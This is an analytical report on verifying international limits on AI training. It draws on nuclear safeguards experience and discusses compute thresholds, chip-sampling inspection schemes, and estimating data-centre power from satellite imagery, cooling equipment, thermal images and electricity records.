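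Antineutrino detectors can usefully monitor a reactor from close by. At the San Onofre power station in California, researchers placed a detector with a volume of about one cubic metre 25 metres from a reactor core. It could reveal a shutdown within five hours and track relative changes in power to about 3.5 per cent over a week. *PROSPECT* (2013) proposed a detector for the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, a much smaller research reactor in a building that offered little protection from cosmic rays. The researchers later installed about four tonnes of scintillator 7 to 9 metres from the core. They recorded about 25,000 antineutrino interactions in 33 days of operation, and two hours of data were enough to show that the reactor was on.

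A secret reactor would be much further from the nearest detector. The table applies the approximation to a reactor with a heat output of 50 MW, enough to produce 8 kg of plutonium in roughly six months.

| Distance | Interactions per day in one tonne | Scintillator needed for one interaction a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 80 | 0.0125 tonnes |
| 1 km | 0.05 | 20 tonnes |
| 10 km | 0.0005 | 2,000 tonnes |
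| 100 km | 0.000005 | 200,000 tonnes |

The last figure is about four times the mass of water in Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in Japan. It is too low, because some antineutrinos change into types that the detector cannot register before they reach it. Other reactors would add a background, as commercial plants do for krypton. A power reactor producing 3,000 MW of heat would give about the same count rate from 775 km away as the hidden one from 100 km. The measurement is therefore practical for checking a reactor whose owner allows a detector nearby, but not for searching a country for hidden reactors.

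### Heat, vibration and magnetic fields

Large plants also give off heat. Kelley describes how the United States used its ambassador's aeroplane to spy on South African nuclear sites in 1979. Thermal images could show when the Pelindaba enrichment plant was running, but not how well it worked. Analysts also didn't know how well Soviet plants worked, so they remained unsure of Soviet uranium production even after they had good figures for the electricity supply.

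Heat measurements can answer a simpler question if the observer already has specific explanations to compare. In 2002, while Iraq was refusing to admit inspectors, informants suggested that it had replaced the generators in an underground power station near Mosul with nuclear equipment. The station was supposed to pump cold water from the bottom of a reservoir to a smaller one on a hilltop, then release it through turbines when demand was high. A satellite image showed that the hilltop water was as cold as the water leaving the dam's turbines, while the surface of the main reservoir was hot from the summer sun, so the station was evidently still pumping water and generating power. Inspectors had visited it in 1991, so they knew what it would look like if the official account was true.

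Researchers at Oak Ridge have tried to learn more by combining many weak signals. Their project, Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios (MINOS), placed sensors in and around the High Flux Isotope Reactor and a neighbouring centre that processes radioactive materials. *Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (2025) lists electromagnetic, radiation, thermal and seismic sensors, as well as microphones for low-frequency sound and for infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. The researchers aimed to work out what was happening at the facilities from data collected over long periods. Pumps, fans and electrical equipment can leave traces in such data, though none of them is specific to nuclear work.

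*AI-Enhanced Radiation Classification in ROS* (2026) cites work by Burt and colleagues, who trained machine-learning models to classify the reactor as on or off from magnetic-field data. A neural network reached a balanced accuracy of 95.7 per cent for one operating cycle, number 488. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "on" periods and the share of "off" periods that the model classifies correctly, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

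This is good evidence that the reactor's state affects the magnetic field around it, but the result covers only one cycle at one reactor and does not show that the model would work elsewhere. Another site would have different pumps, wiring and neighbours, and someone monitoring a secret reactor would have no labelled examples of it switched on and off to retrain the model. Deciding whether a known reactor is running is also much easier than finding one. At a false-alarm rate of 4.3 per cent, a search of 1,000 industrial sites without reactors would produce 43 false alarms.

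### Iran without inspectors

Recent events in Iran show how much the IAEA still depends on access. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran has not updated its declarations or allowed visits under the protocol since then. Inspectors also lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the agency cannot say how many Iran has.

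Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear facilities until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing several of them. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. Some returned later that year. On 19 November, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported inspections at many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected. The next day, Iran ended the agreement on how inspections would resume. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

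By June 2026, Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one other location, but inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the period the report covered. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was again the only site they inspected in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting. Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It says it will return to full safeguards when conditions permit.

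The most serious gap concerns uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but the agency has been unable to verify the stockpile's size, composition or location since the attacks. Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying or whether the uranium was still inside.

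The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex, and that the agency does not know whether it contains nuclear material.

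Electricity use would reveal little about whether such a plant was enriching the missing uranium. Raising all 440.9 kg to 90 per cent, with tails at 20 per cent, would take about 560 SWU. At 100 kWh per SWU, that would use 56,000 kWh, an average of less than 80 kW over a month. Even if Iran's centrifuges used ten times as much, they would draw less than 1 MW, compared with Tarmiya's supply of 175 MW.

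## Nuclear verification as a model for limits on AI training, from 2023

In 2023, researchers began to study in detail whether something like IAEA safeguards could enforce limits on AI training. Writers on AI policy had drawn on nuclear history before, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no earlier work that looked closely at verification. That May, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like an IAEA, and that tracking computing and energy use could help make it workable.

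The comparison with nuclear verification appealed to people who wanted to restrict some AI training without blocking the rest. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, and that inspections have let countries use nuclear power while showing they are not making weapons. AI chips pose a similar problem because a harmful model and a useful one may differ only in their code and data. A government that cannot tell them apart may try to stop both. Shavit sees signs of this in the US decision in October 2022 to stop selling high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern about weapons development.

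### Thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

Some laws already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

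Both laws rely on developers to count their own training compute. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, but neither law provides for inspectors to measure a data centre's electricity use or count its chips.

A treaty between rival governments could not rely on self-reporting as much, and several proposals set much lower limits. The strictest recent one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP. The ban starts slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also ban using more than 10²³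 FLOP to train an existing model further, because governments can no longer prevent people from using the many powerful models that developers have openly released but could still prevent large modifications.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares this draft with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The table shows how long each amount of training would take at a site like Google's in Omaha if, as in the earlier example, all its chips worked on one model at 40 per cent utilisation.

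| Training compute | What it would trigger | Time at a site like Omaha |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring (draft treaty) | 1 minute |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models (draft treaty) | 11 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training (draft treaty) | 1.8 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties under the EU AI Act; licensing (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*); ban (*Toward a Global Regime*) | 18 hours |
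| 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties under SB 53 | 7 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) | 73 days |

Earlier proposals varied just as widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

An observer would only need to rule out months of training at full scale to show that a site like Omaha had stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP. To show that it had stayed below 10²² FLOP, the observer would have to account for almost every minute. Small sites also matter at the lower threshold, because 16 H100s could reach it in about a week. At the 6 MW per 5,000 chips mentioned earlier, those 16 chips would draw about 19 kW, roughly as much as 18 American homes.

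Two of the proposals also limit a site's computing speed. *A Narrow Path* would ban more than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 5,000 H100-equivalents, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 50,000. Omaha would exceed both limits. Speed limits suit outside observation better because they depend only on a site's capacity.

### Shavit's plan to inspect a sample of chips

Shavit proposed checking training through records that the chips themselves would make. The plan has three parts:

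1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model held in its memory. It also stores a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check whether training as recorded would have produced the copy that the chip saved, for example by rerunning parts of it.
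3. Countries that make AI chips track them from the factory onwards, so inspectors know how many each owner has and can choose a random sample.

A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them. If the run lasts as long as the inspection period, the number of chips they must inspect is

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln[1 − (n ÷ C)(1 − e^(−ft))]

where p is the desired chance of catching the run, n is the number of chips it needs, C is the total number of chips, f is how often each chip saves a copy, and t is the length of the period. The expression 1 − e^(−ft) is the chance that a chip has saved at least one copy.

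Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 days would need about 1,290 of them. If each chip saves a copy of the model's weights every ten days on average, inspectors must check about 19,000 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Shavit puts the total at roughly 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

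This favourable comparison depends on the threshold. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. At 10²² FLOP, one or two chips could finish the run in a month, so inspectors would have to check nearly every chip in the world each month. The method also reliably catches only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a copy saved before the run crossed the limit would not show a violation.

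The plan has other gaps. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the plan requires. These chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which chips were training AI. Until someone finds one, the plan would have to let owners exempt some chips, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

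### Baker's lessons from nuclear arms control

Baker asked whether the political obstacles to such a system would be worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia to limit those weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures, although some weaker earlier systems did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record.

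Baker considers secrecy, cost, and a lack of legal powers and precedents the most likely obstacles. Nuclear negotiators found ways around similar problems. For example, inspectors under the New START treaty could count the warheads on a Russian or American missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

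Baker draws a different lesson from the IAEA's failure in Iraq and recommends starting early with a limited system for AI that officials can easily extend. According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators who designed the older safeguards agreements assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them. After that assumption proved wrong, the IAEA gained new powers in each state only once that state had ratified an Additional Protocol.

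Baker concludes with "qualified optimism", on the condition that engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. The argument depends on access to the hardware and gives little reason to expect that governments could verify limits from outside.

### The role of outside observation in later proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil and colleagues, gives outside observation a larger role. Five of its ten methods are "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a country can use without the other side's permission. These are remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five require access to sites or special features in the chips.

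Wasil and colleagues suggest that a reasonably accurate measurement of a data centre's energy use could give a reasonable estimate of how many operations were performed there. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth to judge whether officials had exaggerated it. But they warn that such measurements may reveal only large violations and could be evaded, for example by putting the data centre inside a power station or pumping its heat into a large body of water. Kurchatov had a similar reason for wanting the first Soviet plutonium complex beside a lake.

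Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more sceptical and recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Their main reason is distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, and the sites would need about 120 MW in total but only 6 MW each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government determined to break a treaty could afford it. They think outside detection may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but they would not make a treaty depend on it.

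Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow the division between declared and undeclared activity from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors must check that declared computing is what the owner says it is, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all three tasks.

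| Layer | Evidence | Does it need the owner's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips' records of their own activity | Yes |
| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | Yes |
| Analog sensors | Power, temperature and electromagnetic readings inside the data centre | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | For the most effective versions |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies or admissions | Yes |
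| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted signals and hacking | No |

The third layer is the closest to passive nuclear measurement. Inspectors would estimate the total computing from sensor readings and compare it with the work the owner had declared. For small margins of error, they might need to make and install millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation even from these readings. This layer relies on other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, to check hidden sites.

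In this scheme, satellite images only supplement other methods, as does using overall power draw to distinguish training from other work. Baker and colleagues list both among 15 methods that are either too limited to complete any of the tasks or clearly possible to evade. Outside observation could still make cheating harder. For example, a government that hid a data centre underwater to avoid satellites would need help from one of the few companies that can build one, and the company's employees might reveal the project.

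### Objections to the comparison

Chips emit nothing as distinctive as the neutrons from plutonium. A swipe sample can reveal enriched uranium from a few particles, but Baker (2023) finds "no obvious analogues" for AI. A data centre emits heat and electromagnetic noise, but so do many other buildings full of electrical equipment.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the broader objection that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, whereas AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. This is a strong argument against treating training compute as a measure of danger, but it is less relevant to whether inspectors can measure the compute itself, because computing is a physical process that uses electricity.

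The operations in a training run also cannot be measured once the run is over, whereas inspectors who lose track of plutonium for a year can measure it when they find it again. The trained model remains, but its owner can copy it undetectably and run it elsewhere. An outside observer therefore has to watch throughout the training or find records of it. Shavit's saved copies are an attempt to create such records.

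The most serious problem for a fixed threshold is that the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, is 8 kg regardless of the bomb-maker's skill. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute requirement by a factor of about three each year. They also cite a yearly increase of about 1.6 times in chips' computing per watt. If both rates continued for three years, a developer could reach the same capability with less than 1 per cent of the electricity.

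Shavit responds that the most concerning training runs may be those at the frontier, which are likely to remain large. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest systems so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. Outside measurement has a role under both answers because the largest sites need hundreds of megawatts, but that role does not include enforcing a permanent limit at 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP.

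Supporters of the comparison can also point to the chip supply, which is more concentrated than the supply of uranium. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. Governments could therefore track new chips from the time they are made, which would limit how much computing a hidden site could contain.

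Chips already in use are harder to account for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks if each matched an H100 and the owner could use them all together at 40 per cent utilisation. The bound is therefore too loose to rule out a violation of any threshold in the table.

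## Finding and sizing data centres from outside

A government trying to trace missing AI chips would also want to find the buildings that contain them. Satellites can photograph any large building, but an observer has to recognise the data centres and estimate how much power each can use.

### Recognising a data centre

AI chips produce so much heat that most modern AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI looks for rectangular units with fans on top, which sometimes appear as dark holes in satellite images. It also looks for rows of backup generators beside the building and for a substation, where power arrives from the grid. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

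*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, adds ways to avoid misidentifying equipment and buildings. Generators, unlike cooling units, have no fans, and a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Sites also look different from country to country. American substations usually stand in the open, but operators in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates may put them indoors, and Chinese ones are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out.

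Image resolution limits what an analyst can see. The European Space Agency's free Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres wide, so one of the 5.5-metre fans at Google's Omaha site would fill about a quarter of a pixel. In a commercial image with 30 cm pixels, the same fan is 18 pixels across. Epoch AI therefore uses the free images to see when builders clear land and put up roofs, and buys sharper ones to count fans.

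Most searches start with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site the researchers had already identified in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

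Finding a site without a tip is much harder. FAS warns that even very large data centres may look too ordinary to identify if the analyst doesn't already know where they are. Commercial images are also expensive, at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre according to FAS. Even at $15, photographing a country of 10 million square kilometres once would cost $150 million, and analysts or software would then have to search the images.

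The number of known sites has still grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated coverage at 46 per cent, about three times the share at launch. The low end of its plausible range, 30 per cent, is about twice the launch share.

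This growth shows how much a private group can find in a year from mostly public sources. We can't use it to estimate the chance of finding any particular site, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI looks at cooling equipment to estimate a data centre's power, senior researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The group wants to know a site's power first because it can then estimate computing and cost, but it often has little direct information about power. Cooling equipment is visible and has to be large enough to handle the site's heat.

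The cooling model takes the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space of each unit, and gives a cooling capacity per unit. Epoch AI then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. This overhead is at least 1 and no more than the peak PUE.

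At the Omaha building described earlier, the model's total of 210.5 MW works out at about 30 MW for each of the seven cooling towers. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW. The permit document gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

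The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, but the convention is based on the water cooling by about 5.6 °C in the tower. If Google designed the towers for a different temperature drop, their true capacity would differ in proportion. The check therefore supports only the model's estimate of nominal capacity.

Epoch AI says product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. An analyst can count fans from above but can't see their design speed. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's figures were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But Epoch AI had used the same reference data to adjust the model, so the model may be less accurate at sites outside that data.

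The estimate that 80 per cent of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 is a better guide. For Omaha's 237 MW, this gives a range of 169 to 332 MW. It also allows for the larger possible error. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution, as is commonly assumed for quantities that vary by a factor, fewer than 1 per cent of estimates would be wrong by more than a factor of two. By comparison, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1.1 per cent when inspectors measure a can of plutonium oxide.

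Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. A cooling tower removes heat largely by evaporating water, and each one at Omaha can handle about 30 MW. An air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over coils, typically handles about 1 MW. Epoch AI noticed its mistake at Microsoft's Wisconsin site because 1.5 GW was clearly unrealistic for the building. With a tenth as many units, the same mistake would have given 150 MW, which might not have seemed suspicious.

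The model doesn't work for sites with no visible fans to count. Standard Amazon Web Services buildings, for example, have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Other evidence can narrow the estimate. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six values for total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, from sources that included direct reports and its own models. It settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits list the number and size of diesel generators. Operators often choose generators that can cover a site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly cover much less.

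Floor area is a cruder guide to power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used it for sites whose capacity was not available. The researchers converted addresses to coordinates, matched them to building outlines, and checked satellite and aerial images to judge whether each building could plausibly be a large data centre. They warn that images can be out of date and that an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus.

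Power per square metre also varies widely. A data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, has an announced capacity of 100 MW and a footprint of 100,000 square metres, or 1 kW per square metre. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume that 10 MW of AI computing fits into about 2,000 square metres, which is five times as dense. Some of the difference may come from what each figure includes as part of the site, which an outside analyst would also have to decide.

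### Ajman and Memphis

FAS compared satellite images of the Ajman site with announcements by Khazna, the company building it. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, which was accurate, since a free satellite image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025, it announced in a press release that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule slipped too. It first expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

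Such delays may be common. SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, expects several major American projects to miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved deny that they are behind schedule.

The Ajman images are good evidence about timing, but they provide little check on the site's capacity because the 100 MW figure came from Khazna. Analysts can sometimes learn more during construction than afterwards. FAS suggests that images of an unfinished hall could show how many rows of server racks it will hold, before the roof covers the interior.

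FAS could test its capacity estimates better at Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image labelling two substations, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the second, so FAS inferred that it could also supply 150 MW, for a total of 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility said that it was supplying 150 MW through the first two and that xAI had requested another 150 MW through the third, which would bring the total to 300 MW.

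The agreement is close, but FAS made the comparison after the utility had published its figures, so this was not a blind test. FAS also relied on a substation of known capacity at the same site, much as a neutron counter relies on a reference sample. Without the utility's labels, FAS would have found the size of the third substation much harder to interpret.

Cooling equipment gave a less precise estimate. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI's power estimates based on these ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls within this range.

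The grid connection also did not set an upper limit on the site's power, because xAI was generating electricity there too. An observer who had seen only the substations would have missed this supply. According to FAS, xAI's 2024 permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

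The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their electricity use. FAS accepts that the images can't show chips, but argues that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The results at Memphis are consistent with both views, because the images gave a reasonable range for the power supply but were not the source of the figure of 200,000 chips at the site.

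### Looking for heat

An earlier study reported that data centres warm the surrounding land by about 2 °C on average and by up to 9 °C, with effects reaching 10 km away. If these figures were right, satellites that measure surface temperature could find data centres easily.

A simple calculation makes this implausible. Ground at 15 °C radiates about 5.4 watts more per square metre for every degree it warms. Warming all the ground within 10 km of a site by 2 °C would therefore take about 3.4 gigawatts, or 14 times Omaha's IT power, just to replace the extra radiation. Replacing the heat carried away by the wind would take more.

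*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a more careful test, published in November 2026. Jiawei Jing and colleagues examined 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centres built near Tokyo between 2011 and 2025. They compared the data centres with control sites. They also analysed day and night separately, because heat from servers should be most noticeable when the sun isn't warming the ground.

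Researchers found that the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler during the day after a data centre opened. Modern roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replace. At night, the temperature directly over the buildings hardly changed, and warming across clusters several kilometres wide stayed below 0.3 °C. In dry and continental climates, night-time warming began during construction, before anyone had installed servers, and was similar to that from ordinary commercial buildings such as warehouses. The researchers calculated that the warming reported in an earlier study would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres could release.

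This is strong evidence against searching for data centres by average surface temperature. At Ajman's planned capacity, the heat would amount to 1,000 watts per square metre of the announced footprint, about as much as strong midday sunshine. But the cooling system blows most of it into the air, and the wind spreads it out before it can warm much ground.

Air temperature is more informative close to a site. Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026) reports a study in Phoenix, Arizona, that found air up to 2.2 °C warmer downwind of data centres, with the effect detectable up to 500 metres away. Harper gives a smaller figure for dry climates, less than 1 °C within a few hundred metres of concentrated vents. In either case, an observer would need to know roughly where the data centre was before placing a thermometer.

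Sharper thermal images avoid some of this problem because they show the cooling equipment itself. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu used the warm and cold areas among the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards to identify which parts of the site were active. In March 2026 the company launched a second satellite with the same resolution. The method is limited, though, because the cooling equipment at Rockdale would look much the same if it were cooling AI chips instead of bitcoin-mining machines.

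Drones can get closer. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a survey of a 50 MW data centre that was due to start in October 2025. The cooling units were already on the roof but were all cold, so SynMax concluded that the site was not yet running. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* reports that on 15 July 2026 a drone found cooling units giving off heat at a 100 MW hall that an industry database still listed as under construction, with a start date of 31 July. SynMax sells these surveys and has an interest in publicising successful ones, but both cases show that counting cooling units can mislead an observer about whether a site is running.

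It is harder to work out from a thermal image how much heat a unit is removing. For air-cooled equipment, the heat depends on two quantities:

heat removed per second = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

A thermal camera gives some information about the temperature of a data centre's exhaust air but doesn't measure the airflow, and calculating the heat output requires both. Air that leaves 10 °C warmer than it entered, at 100 kg a second, carries away about 1 MW of heat, and so does air that leaves 5 °C warmer at 200 kg a second. Heat output is even harder to estimate for cooling towers, because much of the heat leaves in water vapour.

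An image could still tighten an upper bound. For example, if three of the seven towers at the Omaha building were cold and the cooling model is right, the other four could remove at most about 120 MW of heat. That bound would apply only for the moment when the satellite passed over. If all seven were warm, the observer would learn much less, because an operator can run every tower at part of its capacity.

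### Searching electricity records

An observer with access to electricity records could look for customers whose use is high and steady day and night, since most commercial buildings use much less at night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation among possible ways to detect large AI data centres.

Data centres are hard to identify by their large, steady load because many other customers have one too. Koopmanschap and Barten list metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are especially similar to data centres because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average.

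Even a government can find it hard to measure such loads on its own territory. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimated that mining probably used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity, a nearly fourfold range. The agency had begun an emergency survey of mining companies but later discontinued it.

The EIA is trying to collect better data on data centres. In March it announced voluntary pilot surveys covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of every data centre with a capacity of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 1,400. Public comments are open until 26 January 2027.

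A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that the survey would include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. It also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities in PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to report customers using more than 50 MW to a register of large loads.

These records would help the US government find large computing sites and check satellite estimates against reported electricity use. But in safeguards terms, the survey collects declarations from owners. A foreign government would see only what the EIA chose to publish, and would need utilities' help to look for sites that owners had left out.

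### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre would have to be for outside observers to struggle to find it. They assumed about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table shows how the visible equipment changes as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
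| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings over 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of all buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small units with outdoor condensers | Similar packaged units: 43% of all buildings |

A 10 MW data centre would have a large group of cooling towers beside a small building, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider anomalous because most cooling towers belong to much bigger buildings. The percentages alone make the case look stronger than it is, because 3 per cent of a million smaller buildings is still 30,000 buildings with cooling towers. But many of those have small rooftop units, whereas a 10 MW data centre would need tall towers on the ground.

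At 1 MW, a data centre's chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100 kW, the data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 1 MW, and at 100 kW the load would be indistinguishable from those of millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone.

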